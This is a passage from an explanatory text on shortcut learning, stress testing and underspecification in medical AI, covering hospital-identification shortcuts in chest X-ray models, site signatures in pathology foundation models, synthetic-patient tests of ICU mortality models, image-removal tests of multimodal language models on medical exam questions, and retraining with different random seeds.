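A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. Covering the token would have done little to hide the hospital. The researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

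Training a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% vs. 32.8%).

None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues tested it on five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column of the table below applies the formula above to each group and is not from the paper.

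| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC from the hospital alone | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital was associated with pneumonia in the training images, the better the network did on new images from the same two hospitals, but it did no better on images from Indiana. In the balanced group, the internal and external scores were nearly equal. The evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal score is stronger than the evidence that it made the network worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

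### COVID-19 and the perfect shortcut

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when laboratory tests were scarce, many groups trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays and reported excellent results. Many took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. In that case *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and a network can achieve a perfect AUROC by using any visible difference between the collections.

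In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model to find out what it had learned. Their first data set combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, most cropped from scientific publications, with the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. For the second, they took both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, hoping that similar sources would leave fewer shortcuts. Networks trained on the first data set did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second also did badly on the first. Although the second data set came from one region, its positive images came from several hospitals and its negative images from a single hospital at an earlier time.

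DeGrave and colleagues tested some other possible causes of the drop. One was the model's complexity, but simpler models, including a logistic regression, lost as much performance. Another was a difference in what counted as a positive case. The Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory, and some may have had normal-looking lungs. Performance was still lower when the only positive cases counted were those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

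Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to prevent the shortcut by cropping each X-ray to the area around the lungs. They trained a network on COVID-19 images from Germany and images of other pneumonia from NIH. Its AUROC was 1.00 on held-out images from those sources and 0.38 on images from others. A score below 0.5 means that the network ranked the two classes in the wrong order more often than not. When both classes came from Valencia, the scores were 0.96 and 0.63. Ben Ahmed and colleagues compare the network to a radiologist who knows the year of each X-ray. That radiologist could identify the pneumonia images perfectly from the year alone, because they all dated from before the pandemic.

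### Methods for finding a shortcut

The easiest check is to train a second network to predict the hospital, scanner or department from the image. If it fails, the disease model is unlikely to be using that variable as a shortcut. Even if it succeeds, the disease model may not be using that information. A buyer without access to the model can ask the vendor for the AUROC at each hospital. If those figures are well below the pooled one, as with Zech's 0.805 and 0.733 against 0.931, hospital identity is probably contributing to the pooled score.

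Developers can go further by rebalancing the training cases so that the disease is equally common at every site, then retraining the model. The fall in the internal score, from 0.899 to 0.739 in Zech's most extreme comparison, roughly measures how much the site had contributed to that score. Rebalancing works only for cues that someone has recorded. It also needs positive and negative cases from each source, so it can't be used on data sets like the first one DeGrave and colleagues built.

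Saliency maps are heat maps of the pixels that most influenced an output. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs by gradually turning a comparison image into the patient's image and adding up how strongly the output responded to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19.

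A saliency map that highlights a printed letter is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, but one that highlights the lungs is much weaker evidence that the model is working properly. The map shows which pixels influenced the model, not which property of those pixels mattered. The model could be relying on the scanner's contrast, which affects the lungs as much as the corners of the image. Ben Ahmed and colleagues retrained their network on more varied sources, but could not tell from its saliency maps whether it still depended on shortcuts.

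Maps can also change with image quality. Antony, Kakileti and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, sent X-rays through WhatsApp, as some rural clinics in India do to get an automated reading. The app compressed some files by up to 95%. The images still looked similar, but several networks gave a different diagnosis for a significant share of them, and the maps moved further outside the lungs. A vendor who checked maps of only the original files would not have seen these changes.

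Counterfactual images show how a picture would have to change for the model's answer to change. DeGrave and colleagues made them with a generative adversarial network, in which one network alters images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They trained it to turn COVID-negative X-rays into COVID-positive ones and back. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or erased markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Unlike a saliency map, this method can show what changed as well as where. But the disease classifiers may ignore some of the differences the generator learns between the two sets of X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the altered images through the classifiers, which reliably gave the opposite diagnosis. This confirmed that the changes together covered most of what the classifiers used, but it didn't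 show how much each change mattered.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a cue by editing that cue in an image. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first patient and rose about a millionfold for the second. Because pasting anything into an X-ray might affect a network's prediction, they repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first patient's predicted odds as much, and about four raised the second patient's more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 pictures, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

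Editing gives the most direct evidence that a model uses a cue, but it can only test cues that somebody has thought of. Removing a suspected cue has the same weakness, as Ben Ahmed and colleagues found when their network failed on new sources despite the cropping. Deleting the part of the image that should matter is often more informative. According to Antony and colleagues, another group found that networks trained on chest X-rays with the lungs removed were about as accurate as networks trained on the lungs alone. Such a result shows that the data set is flawed, whatever a particular model has learned from it.

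All these checks apply only to the trained network being tested. Retraining with a different random seed may produce a network that relies on other cues, so practitioners have to repeat the checks after retraining.

### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Zech and DeGrave trained their networks for particular diagnoses, but many developers in pathology now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of unlabelled tissue images. The model turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding, and developers train a much simpler classifier on the embeddings for each diagnosis. The embeddings may still reflect differences in how each laboratory cuts, stains and scans its tissue, even when the training images come from many laboratories. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues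 (2026) explain that training without labels is designed to capture any difference between images, including differences in staining.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured the problem in ten models, using patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

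$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same medical centre}}$$

Both counts cover all the patches. A score above 1 means that cancer type shapes the embeddings more than the medical centre does. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, the lowest of the better-known models. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type.

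A model can encode a medical centre's signature without the diagnosis depending on it. To look for such dependence, de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. If the medical centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a mistake should have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, the figure among the closest neighbours was over 95%.

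Kömen and colleagues extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found the weakness in every model. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that robustness scores in an earlier version of the study ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised index with a maximum of 1. Models with more training data tended to score higher. Standardising the colours and statistically correcting the embeddings reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, a company that uses this benchmark to promote its own foundation model, but de Jong and colleagues had already found much the same when de Jong was not affiliated with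 the company.

Newer work changes the foundation model itself. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten models extra training to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average score on the revised index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before the extra training, Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node tissue grouped by medical centre, regardless of whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards they grouped by the presence of cancer instead of by centre, even though none of the five centres had contributed images to the extra training. The older Phikon model improved much less on the same tissue, from 0.01 to 0.24. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) also report fewer traces of the source data set after training a small add-on with heavily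 altered images.

Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, which distributes two of the improved models, so an independent test would be useful. Average scores can also hide poor results on individual samples. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scores each sample separately and reports that every patch-level model it evaluated, including those that did well on average, had some samples for which technical differences outweighed biology. A hospital considering a product built on one of these models would need to see results for the finished product on slides from laboratories that contributed no training data.

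### When a shortcut does no harm, and what removing it costs

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what the model is for. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates invasive melanomas from those confined to the top layer of skin, all of which needed removal. The researchers kept photographs with surgical markings because they reasoned that ink mainly causes false alarms on harmless moles, and their data contained no harmless moles. That is sensible, but if doctors mark thicker melanomas more often, the ink still helps the network identify the invasive ones. The researchers acknowledge this as a theoretical risk.

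A model can rely on a cue that predicts a condition at every hospital and still be useless. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), which doctors treat by inserting a tube. Many X-rays labelled pneumothorax in the NIH collection show the tube, which is far easier to detect than the condition. A model that detects the tube could pass external validation at almost any hospital but miss untreated patients in the emergency department. The sepsis models that used antibiotics as an input had a similar flaw. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model can use shortcuts to do well on external data, since patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in both of their data sets.

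A model used at only one hospital can rely on features that might not predict risk elsewhere. If very ill patients there always have their X-rays taken on the portable scanner, its use is real evidence of risk for as long as the hospital keeps the scanner and the practice. But the doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knows how ill the patient is, so the model may be accurate without being much help.

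Removing a cue can lower a model's test score by more than it hurts the model in use. Balancing the hospitals lowered the AUROC of Zech's network by 0.16 on the combined test set. Most of that loss would not affect a doctor at Mount Sinai, who has to rank Mount Sinai patients against each other, because the hospital is the same for all of them. The hospital's pneumonia rate is still legitimate information, but staff can supply it openly, using the Bayes correction described earlier, and update it when it changes. If the network has learned the rate during training, they can't update it without retraining the network.

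It is harder to remove a cue without losing useful information when the cue and the disease overlap. de Jong and colleagues argue that medical centres treat different kinds of patients, so the parts of an embedding that identify the centre probably also contain some biological information, which would be lost if those parts were removed afterwards. Filiot and colleagues report more encouraging results. All ten models improved overall across three collections of diagnostic and molecular tasks, although one model did slightly worse on one collection and a second model did slightly worse on another. A laboratory choosing between the original and altered versions of a model can compare them on its own diagnostic task, using slides from a source that is new to both.

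## Designing stress tests for the intended use

A hospital's past records may contain few patients with dark skin, few blurred photographs and few people whose condition deteriorated overnight. Even if a model does well on those records and shows no obvious shortcut, practitioners may not know how it handles such cases. A stress test uses inputs chosen to find out. D'Amour and colleagues describe it as an attempt to falsify a contract, meaning an explicit statement of how the model should behave.

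### Three types of test

In a stratified test, analysts split an ordinary test set by some feature *A*, such as skin tone, and calculate the score separately for each value *a*:

$$D'_a=\{(x_i,y_i):A_i=a\}$$

Suppose that 90 of the 100 melanomas in the invented skin-lesion example are on light skin and 10 are on dark skin. The overall sensitivity of 80% could then come from detecting 76 of the 90 on light skin (84%) and 4 of the 10 on dark skin (40%). That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but with only ten cases, the true sensitivity on dark skin could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

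In a shifted test, analysts measure average performance on a new distribution *P′* that differs from the training distribution *P* in a specific way. They can create one by applying a transformation *T* to every input and keeping the correct answers:

$$(T(X),Y),\quad (X,Y)\sim P$$

Here *T* might darken each photograph to imitate a badly lit room. Analysts can also collect new data with a different instrument or procedure.

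A contrastive test compares the model's outputs on matched inputs, usually an original and one or more altered copies. Each matched set is

$$z_i=\big(T_j(x_i)\big)_{T_j\in\mathcal{T}}$$

where 𝒯 is the list of alterations. Analysts then count how often the outputs within a set disagree, or check that they fall in the right order.

The averages in a shifted test can hide changes that a contrastive test reveals. Suppose an analyst turns all 1,000 skin photographs upside down, and the model makes 110 mistakes both before and after. The error rate stays at 11%, so the shifted test shows no problem. But if the mistakes fall on entirely different photographs, a contrastive test would show that the model changed its answer for 220 patients because of the camera's orientation.

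### When the output must stay the same and when it must change

Some stress tests make a change that should not affect the model's output, such as turning a photograph upside down before asking for a diagnosis. Others make a change that should affect it. For example, a model that predicts death in hospital should raise its estimate if a patient's blood pressure drops to a dangerous level. A set of tests needs both kinds, because a useless model can pass either kind alone. A model that outputs 10% for every patient passes all tests of the first kind, while one that reacts to any change in its input, even a speck of dust, can pass the second.

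Engineers have paid more attention to stability. One common measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest *K* for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A small *K* means that small changes to the input can only have small effects on the output. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, warn that pushing *K* down in a medical model could make it even less sensitive to a patient getting worse. They call the ability to react to substantial changes responsiveness, and argue that it needs its own tests.

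A stress test can also remove information. If a question can only be answered from an X-ray and the test deletes the X-ray, the model should decline to answer.

### From a required behaviour to a pass mark

Testers begin by writing requirements precise enough that the model could fail them. "Works on phone photographs" is too vague. A clinic could require the skin model to flag at least 75% of melanomas in photographs that patients take at home, and to give the same answer for at least 95% of lesions when the patient takes a second photograph a minute later.

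Testers should next choose inputs that could prove the statement false, such as photographs people have taken of their own shoulders with old phones in poor light. Sharp clinic photographs shrunk to phone size are unlikely to disprove it. Testers should also freeze the model before testing, since D'Amour and colleagues found that stress-test results can change when developers retrain with a different random seed.

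The sample size determines how much a result can prove. If the true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way for a subgroup of 100 cases and about 1.8 points for one of 2,500. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. When analysts compare two groups of very different sizes, the margin for the difference depends mostly on the smaller one. For groups of 100 and 2,500, it is about 9.2 points, and adding more cases to the larger group could only reduce it to about 9.

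The number of test cases affects the pass mark. Suppose a clinic accepts a model only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is above 60%. With 100 cases, a model must get at least 70 right, so one with a true accuracy of 70% would fail almost half the time. With 400 cases, the same model would pass about 99% of the time. A small test therefore rejects many good models if the rule is strict and accepts many bad ones if it is lenient.

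Testers should fix the sample size and the pass mark before they see any results, for the same reason they fix the alert threshold in an external validation. Otherwise they can keep adding cases until the model passes, or decide afterwards that 62% was good enough.

People who stress-test a model need to report every test they ran. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests through bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Readers can allow for a single failure if they know there were 20 tests, but they can't tell how many the model failed if the vendor publishes only the 12 it chose.

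### Mortality models and invented patients

Pias and colleagues applied this kind of testing to models that use 48 hours of measurements to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Their main data set, MIMIC-III, contains 21,139 of these 48-hour records from a hospital in Boston, and 13.2% of the patients died. Most vital signs in the records were close to normal, so a held-out test set drawn from them contained few of the extreme values that a doctor would most want a warning about.

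The researchers therefore created artificial patients by taking five real patients who had survived and had healthy vital signs, and replacing one or more of those signs with critically low or high values. They kept every value within the range found in the real data. They varied signs including blood pressure, blood glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature, as well as scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how well an injured patient opens the eyes, speaks and moves.

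For 12 further cases, they let a model guide the changes. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The researchers instead kept the weights fixed, calculated how the error would change with each input, and moved the inputs a little in the direction that increased it:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)$$

Here *η* is the step size. Repeating the step turned a healthy patient's record into that of a patient who deteriorates over two days.

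The researchers made 177,507 test cases. Two doctors reviewed 18 of them, including all 12 deteriorating patients, and the researchers labelled the rest using normal ranges from the medical literature. They decided that the model should predict death for any patient whose vital signs stayed in a critical range.

Pias and colleagues report that the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the synthetic cases, though results varied widely between models and tests. The table compares a logistic regression with two kinds of LSTM, a recurrent network like the one in Sepsis Watch. The channel-wise LSTM processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

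| Correctly flagged | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign critical | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs critical | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Deteriorating patients | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The logistic regression did badly because its risk estimate can only rise or only fall as a vital sign increases, while both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous. When the researchers raised six vital signs to critical levels together, the model lowered its estimate in every case. It was still the most consistent of the three models on the coma scale, giving every severe injury a risk of at least 30%. The channel-wise LSTM gave 15 severe combinations a risk close to zero.

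Pias and colleagues also tried transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and several decision-tree methods. The transformers responded to both low and high systolic blood pressure, but still missed critically slow breathing and high temperatures. Retraining the LSTM with extra synthetic examples of patients who died, or giving such patients more weight, helped little and sometimes made the model worse.

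The 66% is hard to interpret as an error rate because nobody knows how many patients with one critical vital sign and otherwise healthy readings would die, or how common such patients are. Pias and colleagues acknowledge that the invented patients were far from the training data, as measured by the Wasserstein distance (how far the values in one data set would have to move to match another). The distance from the training data was 33.4 for the cases with several altered vital signs and 12.4 for the ordinary test set. They consider some loss of performance unsurprising but still unacceptable, because such patients could arrive at any hospital.

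The 177,507 cases are also not independent, because nearly all of them were derived from the same five patients. The margin-of-error formula would therefore give intervals that are far too narrow. The 12 deteriorating cases probably favour the LSTM, because the researchers used that network to create them.

The study is much stronger as a test of required behaviour. A doctor would expect any mortality model to raise its estimate when a patient's breathing slows to a dangerous rate, whatever the exact death rate, but several models failed to do so. Pias and colleagues suggest using simple rules to catch obviously ill patients before their data reach a model, though they note that such rules are laborious to write for measurements that change over time.

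### Removing and swapping the images in medical exam questions

Many newer medical products use large general-purpose models that accept both text and images. Developers often advertise these models with scores on medical exam questions. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find out what such scores measure. The main questions came from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, and each combined a short text with one or more images and a list of possible answers.

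The table gives the accuracy of three models before and after each change.

| Questions | Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 743 from NEJM | Image removed | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 66.9% → 37.3% |
| 1,141 from JAMA | Image removed | 86.6% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 69.9% → 68.9% |
| 175 from NEJM that need the image | Image removed | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% | 46.3% → 3.4% |
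| 40 from NEJM | Image swapped for one that fits a wrong answer | 83.3% → 51.7% | 80.8% → 47.5% | 36.7% → 41.7% |

Most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can interpret images. The 175 questions in the third row are more informative because clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer them without the image. Many consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Without the images, GPT-5 scored 37.7%, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. That gap is far outside the margin of about seven points for a test of this size. GPT-4o, an older model, usually declined to answer, as a careful doctor would, so it scored almost zero.

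Another test suggests that the extra 18 points came from GPT-5 relying on familiar combinations of answer options. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without images, the model's accuracy dropped steadily as more options were replaced, reaching 20% once all four wrong options were new, even though the correct answer was still on the list. Many of the questions are available online, and the models may have seen them during training.

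Some of the other results are weaker. When the researchers shuffled the options, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a net loss of ten questions, while its accuracy with images rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, a net gain of eight. Gu and colleagues treat the loss as a sign that the model depends on the order of the options and suggest that the gain may be random variation, but the two changes are about the same size. It would help to know how many answers changed in each direction. The loss is probably real if 15 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, but it could easily be chance if the counts were 25 and 15.

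The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", and GPT-5's accuracy without images rose by about five points. They interpret this as a failure to recognise missing information, which is fair, since "Unknown" was the sensible choice. The rise itself is unremarkable, because ignoring "Unknown" and guessing among the other four options, instead of the original five, would also raise accuracy by five points.

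The image swap is a test in which the answer must change. The large drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could mean that the models stuck to answers they associated with the question, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. They found the replacements through an image search and checked them by hand. In one of their examples, all five models shown gave the same new answer, Paget disease, to an image meant to show a cerebral aneurysm. The models had clearly responded to the new image, which may have illustrated an aneurysm poorly.

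Gu and colleagues combine five of the tests into a robustness score, which illustrates why testers should decide beforehand what the right behaviour is. One part of the score penalises a model for losing accuracy when the image is missing, and another penalises it for staying above chance without the image on questions that need it. GPT-4o's refusals probably lowered its score on the first part and gave it the maximum on the second, so a hospital would learn more from the separate results than from the combined score.

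A hospital that wants a model to draft reports should test it on that task, because good exam results may not carry over. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on the NEJM questions but did slightly worse at writing chest X-ray reports, on all five measures that Gu and colleagues used. Both did far worse at this than MedVERSA, a specialised medical model.

Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes how Bedi and colleagues altered multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third. According to Stanford Medicine, the questions still required the same clinical reasoning. However, a model now had to rule out every other option, which can be harder than recognising a correct one.

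*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max by changing how cases were presented. All four recognised urgent cases equally well. But GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information, while the other three kept theirs. With 40 cases, GPT-5's true rate of such reversals could be anywhere from about 5% to 26%. Its score also fell by 39% under what the paper calls emotional-semantic stress, the largest drop among the four. Gu and colleagues used different tests, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show whether newer models are more robust. A buyer would need to run the same tests on the exact version on offer.

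### Answers that should depend on the patient's circumstances

A medical model's answer can be correct in general but wrong for a particular patient. Li, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, call this a contextual error, an output that looks plausible but misses critical information about the patient or situation. An earlier version of the paper, *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025), traces such errors to two common causes: distribution shift, and training mostly on general medical literature and exam questions, which leave out much of what complicates real care.

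Li and colleagues argue that models should adjust to the specialty, the patient population, the data available and local practice without retraining. For instance, a model that has learned from adult heart patients should reason differently about a child. The paper reports no experiment and does not measure how often contextual errors occur, but it suggests a useful contrastive test. Testers keep the patient's complaint the same, change one fact about the circumstances, and check that the answer changes in the right way.

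Testers can give a model two versions of a case in which a patient with a fever asks what to do. The answer should include an urgent malaria test if the patient has just returned from a region with malaria, but usually not if the patient has not travelled. A second pair could move the same patient from a large hospital to a clinic without a scanner, where advice to get an immediate scan is useless without a plan for transfer. Testers can also add a third version with an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the patient's car, to check that the model isn't simply reacting to any extra detail.

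These tests are expensive because doctors have to decide on the right answer for every version, and they may disagree. Real questions from patients are a good starting point. Monica Agrawal's team at Duke University collected 11,000 real conversations about health, covering 21 medical specialties, to study answers that are technically correct but medically inappropriate (Spivey, 2026, *AI Health Faculty Affiliate Monica Agrawal's Work on Chatbot Safety*). Other researchers can use the collection too.

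Context can also mislead a model. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models medical questions with correct, incorrect or contradictory background information. They found that models fine-tuned on biomedical text owed their strength partly to their ability to use correct information and resist incorrect information. A hospital that plans to feed patient notes into a model needs to test both abilities, because notes contain errors, but a model that ignored the notes would make errors from missing the patient's context.

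### Artificial corruptions and natural shifts

Shifted tests take the least work to build when engineers can create them by damaging images they already have. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, adds noise and other artificial corruptions to test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and keeps the correct labels. Researchers often use it to compare how robust different models are.

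The main objection to testing a model on artificially damaged images is that its performance on them may not predict its performance under the changes it meets in use. A new hospital has different patients, equipment and working practices, and adding noise to existing images reproduces none of these. The score on corrupted images therefore doesn't estimate performance at the new hospital, and neither does the held-out score. Developers who tune a model to resist noise might even make it worse at its intended task, if they blur out fine detail that helps identify a disease.

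Engineers can also collect new images instead of altering existing ones. D'Amour and colleagues cite ObjectNet, a dataset built by changing how photographs were gathered. Such a test is closer to what happens when a model moves to a new setting, but it usually changes several things at once, so a poor score is hard to explain. Artificial corruption is less realistic but easier to interpret. Each damaged image has an undamaged twin with the same correct answer, so engineers can attribute any change in the output to the damage.

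The objection is much weaker when the corruption also occurs in use. The WhatsApp compression described earlier is artificial in that software causes it, but X-rays from some rural clinics do go through it. An engineer who compresses stored X-rays with the same app is therefore testing the model under real conditions. Adding random specks would be much less informative, unless the clinic's scanner produces such specks.

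Stress-test failures and successes also deserve different weight. If a barely visible change to an image reverses a diagnosis, the model has a flaw, although patients may never encounter it. If the model handles every corruption, a clinic still doesn't know whether it will handle images from a new camera. The clinic can check whether the corruption test predicts performance on that camera by testing several candidate models on both corrupted images and a modest number of the camera's photographs. If both tests rank the models similarly, the corruption test is a reasonable way to narrow down a longer list. With only a few models, agreement could be a coincidence, so the clinic should base its final choice on results from the camera's photographs.

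### Coverage and training to the test

No set of stress tests can cover every situation. The mortality models use 17 measurements. If each could only be low, normal or high, there would be 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, combinations, without counting how the values change over 48 hours. Pias and colleagues say exhaustive testing is both unnecessary and impossible in most medical uses. Testers have to choose, and it makes sense to start with situations that are common or in which a mistake would do serious harm.

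Practitioners can also test combinations of changes, because a model that handles single changes well may fail when several occur together, and vice versa. Pias and colleagues found that a network predicting five-year survival from breast cancer never raised an alert for large tumours alone, but flagged at least 90% of cases when the tumour was large, many lymph nodes contained cancer and the cells were of the highest grade. Testing only the extreme combination would not have revealed that the network failed to respond to tumour size alone.

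Once developers know what the tests are, they can train on similar inputs. This benefits patients if the model learns the required behaviour, for example if adding dark photographs to the training data makes it work in dark rooms. But the model may learn to handle only the particular alteration in the test, such as a uniform reduction in brightness. It could then pass the test but still fail in a real room where a lamp lights one side of a lesion.

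A buyer can guard against this by testing the same behaviour on inputs the developers have not seen, such as photographs taken in the clinic's own badly lit rooms. Testers can also keep part of a test set private and replace it regularly. Gu and colleagues recommend that developers report stress-test results alongside accuracy and include them in audits before release. Those reports are more useful to a buyer if they state which of the tested alterations also appeared in training.

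## Retraining the model to see what the test score left undecided

A stress test examines a single trained network. If the developers trained it again, changing only the random seed, the second network could get the same held-out score but fail a stress test the first one passed. A buyer who has seen only one network can't tell whether its good behaviour came from the data and the method or from luck. To find out, developers have to train the model several times and compare the resulting networks.

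### Two models that fit the same data

In the journal version of their paper (2022), D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, underspecified when many distinct predictors can tie on the test. Write *R*(*f*) for the expected error of a model *f* on new cases from the training distribution *P*, and let ε be a difference too small for anyone to care about. The models that count as equally good are then

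$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon=\Big\{f:\;R(f)\le \min_{g}R(g)+\varepsilon\Big\}$$

where *f* and *g* stand for any model the pipeline could return. A good held-out score is evidence that a model belongs to this set, but not of which member it is. That matters if the members behave differently on the cases the model meets in use.

A stripped-down version of the skin-lesion example shows how this can happen. Each photograph has two features, and each feature is either +1 or −1. The first, *x*₁, is +1 if the lesion has an irregular border, and the second, *x*₂, is +1 if there is surgical ink beside it. The answer *y* is +1 for melanoma and −1 for a harmless lesion. At this clinic every melanoma has both an irregular border and ink, and no harmless lesion has either, so *x*₁ = *x*₂ = *y* in every photograph. The model outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and a positive output means melanoma. If training minimises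 half the average squared error, it minimises

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_1+w_2-1)^2$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 give an error of zero. The slope of *L* is the same for both weights, so training always changes them by equal amounts. The gap between them therefore stays the same as it was at the start, when the random seed determined it.

Suppose a patient has a melanoma that nobody has marked with ink. The border feature is +1 and the ink feature is −1, so the model's output is *w*₁ − *w*₂, which equals the starting gap between the two weights.

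| | Starting weights (border, ink) | Weights after training | Held-out error | Output for a melanoma without ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 0.6, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | +0.6 (melanoma) |
| Seed B | 0.0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 (harmless) |

Nothing in the clinic's data favours one copy over the other. A developer who trained only with seed B would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Telling an undecided model from misleading data

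The copies would all fail in the same way if the ink predicted the diagnosis better than the border did in the training data. Suppose the border matches the diagnosis in 80% of photographs and the ink matches it in 95%, with equal numbers of melanomas and harmless lesions and no other link between border and ink. The squared error then has a single minimum, at weights of about 0.16 for the border and 0.81 for the ink, and training reaches it from any starting point. Every copy therefore outputs −0.65 for the melanoma without ink and classifies it as harmless.

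D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by a structural mismatch between the training data and the place of use. Retraining the model with different random seeds helps to separate the two. If every copy fails the same stress test by about the same amount, the data or the method is the likely cause, and a new seed won't help. If some copies pass and others fail, the pipeline can produce an acceptable model but doesn't ensure that it will.

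Retrained copies of a real model often share a weakness but differ in how severe it is. For example, all the copies may do worse on images from a new camera, some much worse than others. Developers can then report the average score across copies, which shows how much performance the pipeline usually loses, and the spread around it, which shows how much depends on the random seed.

### What happened when researchers changed only the seed

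D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, each with a different random seed. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on pixelated versions of them. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart on the pixelated images and less than half a point apart on the ordinary ones.

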